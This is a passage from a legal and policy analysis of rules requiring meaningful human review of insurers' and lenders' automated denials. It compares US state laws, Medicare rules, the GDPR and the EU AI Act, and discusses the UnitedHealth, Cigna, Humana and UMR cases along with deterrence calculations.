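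If the law requires only that a clinician decide, without defining what deciding involves, an insurer can argue that a doctor's click to approve a denial is enough, since the doctor had a license and the power to refuse. The requirement still has some value, because it stops a firm from removing the doctor altogether and identifies someone who is responsible for the denial.

California's law also says how the clinician must decide, "by reviewing and considering" the recommendation, the history and the circumstances, so a doctor who processed the batch without opening any files would violate it. CMS's requirements lead to the same result for Medicare Advantage, since a plan must base each decision on the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Georgia's law is less clear, because an insurer could argue that clicking counts as participating.

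Florida's bill would have covered the batch too, but only if the software counted as AI. The bill required independent analysis of a claim where an "artificial intelligence system" or "machine learning system" had assisted. Cigna maintains that PxDx, which compares billing codes with a list, uses no AI. The December 2025 version of the bill also covered any "algorithm," defined as a mathematical process that uses rules to give prescribed results. That definition fits PxDx well, but the later text dropped the word. A regulator could still have argued that the bill's broad definition of AI included a program that produces recommendations. California and Georgia avoid this argument by adding "other software tool" to their lists of covered technologies.

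Older laws that never mention AI can also apply to batch denials. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim. The Labor Department relied on ERISA's rules when it accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each case. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate people whose claims it had improperly denied, according to KFF. The case shows that a regulator can act on a general standard if it has evidence of how the firm made its decisions, although a settlement is not a court's interpretation of that standard.

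A drafter who wanted to catch the batch without relying on a definition of AI could write:

*Before an insurer refuses, reduces, delays or ends payment for any reason, a person qualified to judge the question must open the claimant's file, record a provisional decision before seeing any software's recommendation, and record the facts that support the final decision.*

This wording requires actions that an examiner can verify, rather than a state of mind. But it cannot ensure a good decision, as Ziegler argues about the Medicare Advantage rule. UnitedHealthcare, Cigna and Humana all claim that people already review their denials, and CMS wrote that many plans might already be interpreting its earlier rules the way it proposed. If those plans were still denying necessary care, requiring the same procedure again would change little. Ziegler would have CMS track and penalize inaccurate denials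 instead. Ziegler's argument is a good reason to measure outcomes as well, but a weaker reason to drop the required procedure, because the plans' claims to comply do not establish that their reviewers examined the files.

### Minimum times and maximum caseloads

None of the American rules described here sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. California limits how long a plan may take, but a deadline alone pushes reviewers to work faster if requests increase and the insurer doesn't hire more staff.

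Legislators have reasons not to set a minimum review time. A doctor can confirm in 20 seconds that a claim is a duplicate, while the record of a month in intensive care may take an hour to read. A minimum of five minutes would be too long for the duplicate and too short for the intensive-care record, and firms might treat five minutes as enough for everything. The legal standard is itself open-ended, since neither Congress nor the health department has issued a binding definition of medical necessity, partly because patients differ and medicine keeps changing. A minimum is also easy to evade, since a reviewer could open ten files at once, wait five minutes and deny them all.

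One argument for putting a number in the rule is that an examiner can check it without deciding whether any individual denial was right. A number also holds competing insurers to the same minimum, whereas each firm can interpret "review and consider" to require as little review as it is willing to risk.

A limit on caseloads avoids some of the problems with a minimum time, and American law already sets one for a different kind of review. Federal rules for medical laboratories limit a technician who screens cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each technician based on their accuracy, and it may not use the 100 as a performance target. A single number suits smears better than insurance claims because smears are more alike, but combining an absolute ceiling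 with personal limits based on tested accuracy would work for claims reviewers too.

For claims, the ceiling could be high enough to catch only extreme cases. If it assumed an average of two minutes per denial, a doctor working 160 hours a month could deny up to 4,800 claims. The Cigna doctor who denied about 60,000 claims in a month denied about 12.5 times that many. A naviHealth medical director deciding 27 cases a day, as estimated earlier, would decide about 540 in 20 working days, well below the limit.

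A reasonable average review time can still include many quick denials. A reviewer who spends 18 minutes on each of ten cases and 13 seconds on each of 90 others averages about two minutes per case. So the rule should also require a count of denials that took less than, say, 30 seconds.

These numbers probably work best as a presumption. An insurer whose reviewers fell below the average, or issued too many very quick denials, would have to prove that they had examined the cases. It could do so by showing that the quick denials were duplicates. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records and leaves room for software that makes careful review faster.

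### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A firm may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which matters for life and health insurers. European law can therefore allow a lender to refuse an applicant automatically and provide a reviewer only if the applicant asks, but California requires the clinician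 to act before the denial.

"Solely" raises the same difficulty as "sole basis," but European data-protection authorities have addressed it in guidance. They advise that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. On this reading, all 50 denials would still be solely automated decisions despite the doctor's click.

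The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, produced a score for her. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, she could have lost the protection of Article 22 altogether, because the lender could have said that its employee made the decision, while SCHUFA could have said that the lender did.

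The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. A company that scores applicants for many banks therefore cannot avoid Article 22 simply because each bank has someone sign the refusals.

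The court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, and another interviews such applicants and refuses 70%. The ruling probably covers the first bank's use of the score, while the second bank has a better argument that its staff decide. But the first bank's staff may have examined every file and usually agreed with an accurate score, so its high refusal rate is hard to interpret for the same reason that a low override rate is.

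The AI Act instead regulates the system and the people who supervise it, rather than each decision. Its high-risk category covers credit scoring and life and health underwriting for individuals, but not fraud detection, car and home insurance, or loans to companies. A program that only settles claims also seems to fall outside this category, because handling a claim is not the same as pricing a policy.

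Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few laws mention. Another article requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The EU has postponed these duties.

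Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to examine each application. A lender could comply by having a trained employee monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where it generally requires two competent people to verify each match before anyone acts on it. A refused borrower in Europe must still rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR to have their own case reviewed.

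### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025, many American health insurers pledged to have medical professionals review every prior authorization request they decline for clinical reasons. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said this standard was already in place.

Little public evidence shows whether insurers have kept the pledge. The inspector general's denial and appeal figures come from June 2024, a year before the pledge, and do not include review times. Insurers would not have needed to change much to comply, because few reported in the NAIC survey that they used AI to deny requests. The pledge also covers only prior authorization, so Cigna could have kept it while using PxDx to deny claims after treatment. It does not define review, so a doctor who spent a few seconds on each request could arguably satisfy it.

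The Senate subcommittee has asked UnitedHealthcare and CVS for their staffing figures since 2023. If requests per reviewer fell after the June 2025 pledge, that would be weak evidence that the companies had started to review more carefully. Review times from before and after the pledge would be much better evidence.

### Objections about cost and delay

Insurers can object that a review requirement will raise their costs and that customers will pay those costs through premiums. The Florida House's staff expected the state's bill to impose some costs on insurers that use AI, but called the amount indeterminate.

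Limiting the rule to adverse decisions keeps the cost down. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 120, ten minutes of a doctor's time on each denial costs $3,000 at $150 an hour, or $3 per request. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $25,000. Insurers that say they already review every denial cannot easily argue that requiring it would be expensive, although they could reasonably object to the cost of keeping new records.

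The objection is stronger for small claims. A ten-minute review of a claim for a $135 nerve test costs $25. If fewer than about 19% of the claims flagged by software deserved refusal (25 ÷ 135), the insurer would save money by paying them all, and its customers would then fund some unnecessary tests. One solution is to let insurers automatically return claims with missing or inconsistent codes for the doctor to correct, as long as the insurer does not describe the service as medically unnecessary. The rule would require a clinician only if the insurer still refused to pay after the correction.

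Slow reviews, like careless ones, can harm a patient waiting in hospital for a nursing-facility place. If the insurer denies 120 requests every working day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews require 20 hours of work a day. Two doctors working eight hours each can complete 96, so the backlog grows by 24 a day and reaches 240 after ten working days. A third doctor would prevent the backlog for $1,200 a day.

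A rule can make the insurer, rather than the patient, bear the risk of understaffing. SB 1120 kept the state's existing deadlines, with an exception if the plan lacks necessary information, needs an expert or has asked for another examination. A legislature could go further and make approval automatic if no qualified person has examined the request by the deadline. Insurers would then approve some requests that they should have refused, but they could avoid this by hiring enough reviewers. The rule would also need to limit requests for more information, which insurers could otherwise use to postpone the deadline.

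None of this needs to slow approvals. Georgia's law expressly permits software to automate tasks and take part in decisions, and Florida's bill would have allowed it to recommend approvals and denials. State Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, who sponsored Georgia's law, said insurers "can use AI" but must involve a person in any denial, according to WGAU's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions*.

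### The rules compared

A dash means that the wording discussed above does not address the point, although other laws may.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Who reviews | What they must examine | Independence from software | Record of each decision | What the person is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change based on medical necessity | Licensed clinician competent in the issue | Provider's recommendation, history, circumstances | Software may not supplant providers' decisions | — | Reasons and criteria; doctor gets reviewer's name and number |
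| Medicare Advantage rule and guidance | Full or partial denial based on medical necessity | Health professional with appropriate expertise | History, recommendations, notes; reassessment before ending post-acute care | Prediction alone is not enough | Documents relevant to the review | Specific reasons |
| Georgia SB 444 | Adverse decisions in utilization review | Review agent, with a clinical peer participating | — | Software may not supersede the peer's judgment | — | — |
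| Iowa HF 2635 (House amendment) | Denial, delay or downgrade in prior authorization | — | — | AI may not be the sole basis | — | — |
| Florida HB 527 (not enacted) | Any denied claim or reduced payment | Person with authority to adjust or deny the claim | Facts of the claim and policy terms | Separate analysis if AI assisted | Reviewer, date, time and basis | Contact details and a statement about AI |
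| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Person able to change the decision, usually on request | The person's point of view | Token involvement does not count | — | Criteria used and, on request, the deciding factors |
| AI Act Article 14 | Use of high-risk systems, including credit scoring and life and health pricing | Trained overseer with authority | — | Overseer must be able to disregard or reverse output | — | — |

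## Getting evidence from firms

Most of these rules do not require a firm to record how it reviewed each decision, so an outsider who wants to know whether a person examined the files has to obtain records the firm keeps for its own purposes. Patients can demand these records in a lawsuit, and regulators can in an examination. Everyone else depends on what the law requires firms to publish.

### What to ask for

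| Record | What to request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | When the reviewer opened the file, opened each document and saved the decision | Denials signed in batches or without reading |
| Reviewers | Each reviewer's license, hours worked and cases decided per day | Caseloads too large for human review |
| Software output | The score, forecast or recommendation the reviewer saw, beside the final decision | When reviewers depart from the software |
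| Performance targets | Targets, scorecards and discipline records for everyone who handles a case | Pressure to agree with the software |
| Bonus terms | The formula for each bonus and the amounts paid | Rewards for speed or for denials |
| Vendor contracts | Fees, promised savings and audit rights | The vendor's incentives, and whether the insurer can get its logs |

The request should be for one row per decision, not averages, and for the software's original output in each case. If the firm has since updated its model, running an old case through the new version may produce a forecast the reviewer never saw.

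A firm generally has to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but it may have deleted the access logs for routine denials before anyone complained. A regulator can prevent this by requiring firms to keep these logs for a set period.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, naviHealth's forecasting program. The widely quoted "90% error rate" for the program comes from their complaint. Potter explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it has the same weakness as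 any overturn rate.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Federal Medicare law preempts the others, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The two claims survived because they rest on UnitedHealth's promise in its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out members' benefits, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Tunheim later clarified that the patients can sue only over breaches of that document.

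The ruling lets patients demand a company's records without relying on any law about AI. But it depends on wording that the insurer chose, so a plan that did not say who decides claims would give its members a much weaker case. CMS could remove this weakness by requiring every plan to include the promise in its Evidence of Coverage.

UnitedHealth then asked the court to split discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, into two stages. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the eight named plaintiffs' cases, and UnitedHealth would then have sought judgment before producing evidence about anyone else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) explains that splitting discovery would save time only if UnitedHealth won the first stage, and that otherwise the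 patients would have to go through discovery twice. Elkins also expected endless arguments over which documents belonged to which stage.

Eight cases would also have been too few to reveal a pattern. If doctors had skipped 20% of the files and the plaintiffs' eight were a random selection, the chance that doctors had examined all eight would still be about 17% (0.8⁸).

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

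The patients' next motion covered seven categories of evidence. On March 9, 2026, Elkins granted at least part of each one, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) sets out:

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies and training | Documents on nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Documents on rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
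| nH Predict | How it works, what it was for and who developed it | Its source code, rules, data and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Plans for post-acute claims and projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Records of internal investigations |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for post-acute coordinators and medical directors | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
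| Internal oversight | The AI review board's work on nH Predict and its members' names | — |
| Decisions to end cover | Contact details for staff who made these decisions for 300 patients, and the names of nH Predict trainers | The names of all the thousands of staff involved |

The ruling on staff incentives is particularly useful because UnitedHealth had produced performance documents only for medical directors, although the 1% target applied to care coordinators. An outsider who relied on the company's selection would have missed the records most likely to show pressure to follow the forecast.

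UnitedHealth also objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins ruled that the earlier records were relevant because they could show whether the company's practices changed. Elkins cited the Senate subcommittee's finding that the company's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled, so the subcommittee's investigation helped the patients obtain the company's records.

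The refusal to order production of the source code may not matter much, because the patients need only each forecast and each end date to check whether cover tends to end on the forecast date. A bigger gap is that none of the seven categories specifically covers file-access logs, which the patients would need to measure how long each review took.

The 300 patients could provide a much better sample than the eight plaintiffs. If no one had read the files of 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unread files in the whole class would be about 15% to 25%. This estimate is valid only if someone picks the 300 at random, which the order does not require. The plaintiffs' lawyers will also have to learn from the staff, or from other records, what happened in each case.

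UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to hand over the records. It said it could not meet that deadline because they covered nearly a decade, and the court gave it until April 29, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) allowed another brief delay.

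### The dispute over damages

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate doctrine as a defense. The doctrine bars damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. The patients argue that they overpaid for insurance because they did not get the review they were promised. If a member paid $50 a month for a plan worth only $45 without that review, the loss would be $5 a month. UnitedHealth argues that such a claim challenges a premium that CMS had approved. The patients reply that they accept the premium and want compensation for a service they did not receive.

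In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients objected that UnitedHealth had known about their overpayment theory since 2023 and had identified the defense by May 14, but waited until August 10 to ask permission to add it. Elkins allowed the amendment on September 1 and gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). UnitedHealth Group added the defense three days after that ruling, in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). No court has decided whether the defense applies. If it succeeds, the patients could still seek compensation for the breach of contract itself, which they have put forward as an alternative.

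The dispute could also bring out new evidence. The patients say they would need to find out what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict and what CMS approved. They have also requested the company's Medicare Advantage bids since 2017 and the analysis of post-acute care behind them. UnitedHealth did not agree to produce the bids when it first responded. The bids would help answer the question about competition, because they could show whether the company expected fewer nursing-facility days and used the savings to bid lower.

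### The Cigna lawsuit

Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the company argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx, its system for matching billing codes. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

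This supports the view that a clinician who only clicks does not satisfy a law requiring a clinician to decide. But Drozd was interpreting Cigna's plans, not a statute, and at that stage a judge asks only whether the patients have a plausible claim. Drozd allowed some patients to proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA and California's unfair competition law. The claim for unpaid benefits failed because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to those benefits.

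Drozd also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. Patients can't easily check this before they sue, since the insurer holds the record of which system handled each denial. A rule could require the denial letter to name the system.

Cigna described the review in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it and the patients filed together. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. It also called the 1.2-second average inaccurate. If Cigna is right, the directors did more than click to approve denials, but its list does not mention the patient's medical record. Time logs could show how long the directors spent, but the court would still have to decide whether checking codes against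 a policy is a medical judgment.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The case shares evidence and witnesses with *Snyder*, a similar case in Connecticut, so Cigna's employees testify only once. The parties proposed that the patients file their request to represent a class by October 29, 2026, and that written arguments on the request end in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

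### The Humana lawsuit and the class hurdle

Humana also used naviHealth. In August 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Humana members to proceed with claims for fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). This is a wider set of claims than survived against UnitedHealth.

According to a *Joint Status Report* (2026) from both sides, the Humana patients have subpoenaed naviHealth, and three former naviHealth employees, whom the patients' lawyers represent, have produced documents in response to Humana's subpoenas. Outsiders investigating a firm that uses a contractor should also seek evidence from the contractor, because it may hold the time stamps and software output. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the patients until October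 15, 2026, to ask to represent a class, and the written arguments run until April 2027.

How much these cases are worth is likely to depend on whether patients can sue as a class, and poor records can prevent them from doing so. In March 2026 another judge in Minnesota refused to certify a class of patients suing UMR, a UnitedHealth unit, over HIV-prevention coverage. The patients' expert had tried to identify class members by inferring from claims data why doctors had ordered certain tests, a method the judge found unreliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). A firm that does not record which denials its software influenced may therefore be harder to sue than one that does. This is another reason for a minimum-review rule to require a record of each decision.

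No court has yet ruled on the merits of the UnitedHealth, Cigna or Humana cases. The rulings so far allow the patients to seek evidence, but they do not establish that any insurer's review was nominal.

### Examinations and audits

Regulators can obtain records without suing. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have issued a version of it. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. Under it, insurers should keep a written program for governing their systems, with controls that reflect the potential harm to customers and how much people take part in the final decision. It also lists the documents a department may request, including vendor contracts and test results.

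These documents are a good starting point, but a written program only describes what a firm intends to do. An insurer could have an excellent policy on human oversight and still employ a doctor who denies 60,000 claims a month.

The NAIC's AI evaluation tool, the common set of questions that twelve states have been piloting, collects more detail. Its four parts cover how much a company uses AI, how it governs that use, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. Examiners can learn from the answers which systems affect adverse decisions, but they will detect little nominal review in the pilot unless they follow up by requesting the records of individual cases.

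They can do this in a market conduct examination, in which a state insurance department checks how a company treats its customers, often by reviewing a sample of files. Suppose that 5% of an insurer's denials received only nominal human review. A random sample of 100 denials has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), but the examiner needs the access log to recognize it.

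The examiner also has to decide how many failures are acceptable. The NAIC's handbook for these examinations uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims. An insurer with 300,000 denials could leave 15,000 of them (5%) unexamined and stay below that rate. The benchmark allows for clerical mistakes, and it is too high for a practice the insurer has chosen.

In 2025, Texas gave its insurance commissioner a broader power to audit a utilization review agent's use of automated decision systems at any time, without waiting for a scheduled examination. Because the power applies to agents, it can cover contractors as well as insurers that do their own reviews. But the commissioner might not use it, and the logs might no longer exist by the time of an audit.

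State regulators also can't get evidence in some of the most important cases. Federal law leaves them little authority over Medicare Advantage beyond licensing and solvency, or over self-insured employer plans, so CMS and the Labor Department would have to request those records. In lending, bank examiners can ask for similar evidence but generally keep their findings confidential.

### What insurers must publish

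Under a CMS rule issued in January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must publish annual figures on prior authorization, starting in 2026. These include the shares of requests they approve, deny and approve after appeal, and the average time from request to decision. That average measures how long patients wait, so it doesn't show how much time a doctor spends on each request. A doctor could spend five seconds on a request that waited three days in a queue.

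Insurers publish one combined rate for all services, which can hide a large change in one of them, as UnitedHealthcare's overall rate did for nursing facilities between 2019 and 2022.

The inspector general had to collect separate data to compare insurers by type of facility. In its July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argued that gaps in the reporting requirements still allow insurers to hide the full extent of their denials. The subcommittee asked whether the company would support a rule requiring insurers to report post-acute requests by type of facility.

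Other questions in the letter cover decisions to end care, which the inspector general's figures on admissions do not include. The senators asked how many termination notices the company had sent to nursing-facility patients, how long the patients had stayed and how many appeals succeeded. They also asked how many patients had received another notice after winning an appeal, and how soon. An overturn rate would not reveal these repeat notices. If a patient wins an appeal, gets a second notice a week later and gives up, the insurer has reversed one denial but still ended the care early.

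The senators also requested copies of any policies adopted since October 2025 to keep software from unduly influencing clinicians. But their letter is not a subpoena, and the subcommittee's chairman did not sign it.

### Speed, depth and publicity

| Route | Speed | Depth | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | More than two years from UnitedHealth's being sued to the main production order | Emails, targets, staff records and testimony | Most documents stay confidential, though some appear in court filings |
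| Examination or audit | Can start without a lawsuit, but may take months | Individual files and logs, if the examiner asks for them | Final report may be public, but working papers usually are not |
| Required reporting | Yearly | Totals for all services | Open to everyone |
| Inspector general or Senate inquiry | Two years from the June 2024 decisions to the inspector general's reports | Decision data, and sometimes internal documents | Public report |

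Lawsuits give the most detailed evidence of motive, but other patients and regulators may never see it. ArentFox Schiff notes that the material UnitedHealth produces in discovery will not be public. A Senate inquiry can publish more. A Senate subcommittee's 2024 report drew on over 280,000 pages from three insurers. However, inquiries on that scale are too rare for routine supervision.

Journalists at ProPublica and STAT obtained the first detailed evidence about PxDx and nH Predict from internal documents and former employees, not through any of these routes. Legislators could make such disclosures safer by protecting employees who tell a regulator that human review is only nominal.

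An examination is the most practical way to test human review, because the examiner can see the logs and does not have to prove that anyone lost money. Published figures could help examiners decide which firms to examine first. Insurers could add two figures to their annual reports: the share of denials that a reviewer decided in under 30 seconds, and the most denials that any one reviewer issued in a month. Cigna's monthly scorecards suggest that at least some insurers already have this data. Reviewers could lower the first figure by leaving files open on their screens, so examiners should check it against the documents that reviewers opened in a random sample of cases.

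## Making penalties exceed the savings

An examiner who finds that nobody read an insurer's denials can prove that the insurer broke a minimum-review rule. The insurer may still keep issuing denials without review if it expects to pay less in penalties than it saves on reviewers.

### The deterrence condition

A firm that cares only about money will keep reviewing cases if:

p × S > G

For the expected penalty to exceed the savings, S must be greater than G ÷ p, where S is the total sanction, G is the gain from cutting review, and p is the probability that the firm will have to pay the sanction. The two competing insurers in the earlier example each gained $2 million by cutting review, so the sanction on each would have to exceed $20 million if the chance of paying were 10%, and $200 million if it were 1%.

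Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering nominal review, acts on half of the cases it discovers and wins 70% of those it acts on. Then p, the probability that a firm pays, is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7%, and the sanction must be about 14 times the gain.

Patients' complaints are unlikely to raise the chance of detection, p, by much. KFF found that insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 73 million in-network claims in 2023, and that patients appealed only 1% of them (cited in Chatlani, 2025, *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*). Most first appeals go to the insurer, so the regulator may never hear of them.

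Delay also weakens a penalty. If a firm can earn 5% a year on its money, a $1 million penalty due in eight years costs it only about $677,000 today.

The condition is a simplification, because many firms follow a rule just because it is the law, and bad publicity can cost more than a fine. But the size of a penalty, such as the $2.5 million that Earnest paid, does not by itself show whether it deters, because that also depends on what the firm gained and how likely it was to get caught.

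### The UMR case

UMR, the claims administrator in the US Labor Department settlement over bulk denials mentioned earlier, is a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that handles claims for self-insured employer plans. According to the department, it worked for at least 2,136 such plans and served more than five million people. The employers or their plans fund the benefits, so UMR does not keep the money when it denies a claim.

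The US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) concerns two practices. The first was UMR's handling of claims for urine drug screens, which the plans covered if they were medically necessary. The department alleged that UMR never checked whether they were, and that it denied every claim for a drug screen from August 2015 to August 25, 2018. UMR then began to pay for some screens done in emergency rooms and urgent care centers, but kept denying all the others. According to the department, UMR made this change because it had found that patients won 98% of appeals over emergency room screens.

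Until October 2019, UMR told patients the screens were not medically necessary, although nobody had assessed whether they were. After that, it said it had asked their provider for more information and would reconsider the claim if the information arrived in time.

The second practice involved emergency room visits. Federal law requires plans to judge a visit by whether a "prudent layperson," someone with average medical knowledge, could reasonably have thought the symptoms were an emergency. A patient with chest pain can meet this standard even if the cause turns out to be indigestion. For about 371 plans, UMR instead checked the final diagnosis against a list of codes and denied the claim if it found no match. The department alleged that UMR considered nothing else before the first denial. Patients could challenge the denial informally by telephone, but UMR didn't tell them they could.

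The department sued on July 31, 2023, and the two sides filed a settlement in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) reported the court's approval on March 20. UMR admitted no wrongdoing. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) sets these terms:

| Subject | What the order requires |
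|---|---|
| Total payments | At least $20.25 million |
| Drug screens | $68.85 per claim, plus up to $103.27 for patients who prove they paid more |
| Emergency visits, current client plans | UMR decides the claims again and pays what the plan owes |
| Emergency visits, former client plans | Up to $353.22 per claim for patients who prove what they paid |
| Penalty | 10% of the drug-screen payments, reduced from 20% |
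| Old protocols | UMR may not use them unless the law changes, and must give 60 days' notice |

UMR can charge the payments to its client plans, which is defensible because the plans would have paid valid claims if UMR had approved them. But this makes the $20.25 million a poor measure of what the case cost UMR. The company had to pay the penalty, the administrative costs and its own lawyers, and it had to ensure that the payments reached the minimum. If the whole $20.25 million went on drug screens, the penalty would be about $2 million.

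The penalty on a basic drug-screen payment is $6.89, or 10% of $68.85. Five minutes of a reviewing doctor's time costs $12.50 at the rate assumed earlier. So UMR would save more by skipping the review than it would pay in penalties, even if it were caught every time. The original 20% penalty would have been $13.77, barely more than the saving. UMR's legal and administrative costs could change this result, but the settlement does not list them.

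The order also does little to establish whether anyone at UMR now examines drug-screen claims. UMR must report its payments every quarter, and the department may check the records of up to 50 payments each time and request up to 300 revised benefit statements in total. The department can use these samples to confirm that patients and hospitals were paid, but not to learn how UMR decides new claims. It had originally asked the court to make UMR reform its procedures and decide every affected claim again.

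The department had reasons to settle for less, since a trial could have taken years and ended in a loss. The US Department of Labor told the court in its *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the terms followed several days of mediation and would pay people for claims UMR had denied. A fixed payment also spared both sides from working out, years later, which drug screens had been necessary.

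Someone whose drug-screen claim UMR denied in August 2015 could have waited nearly ten years for the basic payment of $68.85. UMR began denying all drug screens that month, and the department alleged that it was still denying most of them when the lawsuit began almost eight years later. The settlement took about another 20 months, and UMR then had 90 days to send the basic payments.

Most of that delay came before the lawsuit, so earlier detection would have helped patients more than faster courts would have. UMR's appeals data showed a problem by August 2018. If the department had collected overturn rates for each type of claim, it could have seen the 98% five years before it sued.

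### Foreclosure affidavits

Regulators have dealt with nominal review before. In many US states, a mortgage company must go to court to take a borrower's home, and it usually supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claims to know the facts of the loan. In 2010 it emerged that employees at several large companies had been signing thousands of these affidavits a month without checking the files, a practice that became known as "robo-signing." Some of the companies temporarily halted foreclosures.

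In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required people signing affidavits to verify the facts first, and an independent monitor checked compliance.

The $25 billion settlement covered unread affidavits along with other complaints about how the companies treated borrowers, and most of its value took the form of mortgage relief. But it came less than two years after the scandal broke, much faster than in the UMR case. It also bound the five biggest companies at once, so none had to fear that the others would save money by going back to unread affidavits.

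The companies' best defense was that most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their loans. An insurer could likewise argue that most of the denials it issued without reading the files were correct. In both cases, the people harmed are the exceptions, and the firm can't identify them without reading the files.

### Debt-collection law firms

The most detailed orders on human review come from debt collection. A lawyer who signs a lawsuit vouches that they have looked at the case, but some firms were filing so many suits that their lawyers could hardly have looked at each one.

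The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, in July 2014. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), the firm filed more than 350,000 collection suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2013, with no more than 16 lawyers at a time. Support staff, working with an automated system, chose whom to sue and drafted the documents. The firm expected its lawyers to spend less than a minute on each suit, and they mostly checked spelling and grammar. One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in two years. That lawyer would have had about 1.7 minutes for each suit if he or she had worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else.

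Most people either did not respond to the suits or settled. When people did respond, the firm routinely gave up, and it dropped more than 40,000 suits after serving them. The firm strongly denied the allegations, according to the Washington Examiner's *US consumer bureau sues debt-collection law firm*.

Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt, and Bock then sued the firm for filing the case without a proper review. Computer records showed that a lawyer had Bock's file open for four seconds. The lawyer reviewed 673 suits that day and approved 663 of them. At four seconds each, all 673 reviews would have taken about 45 minutes.

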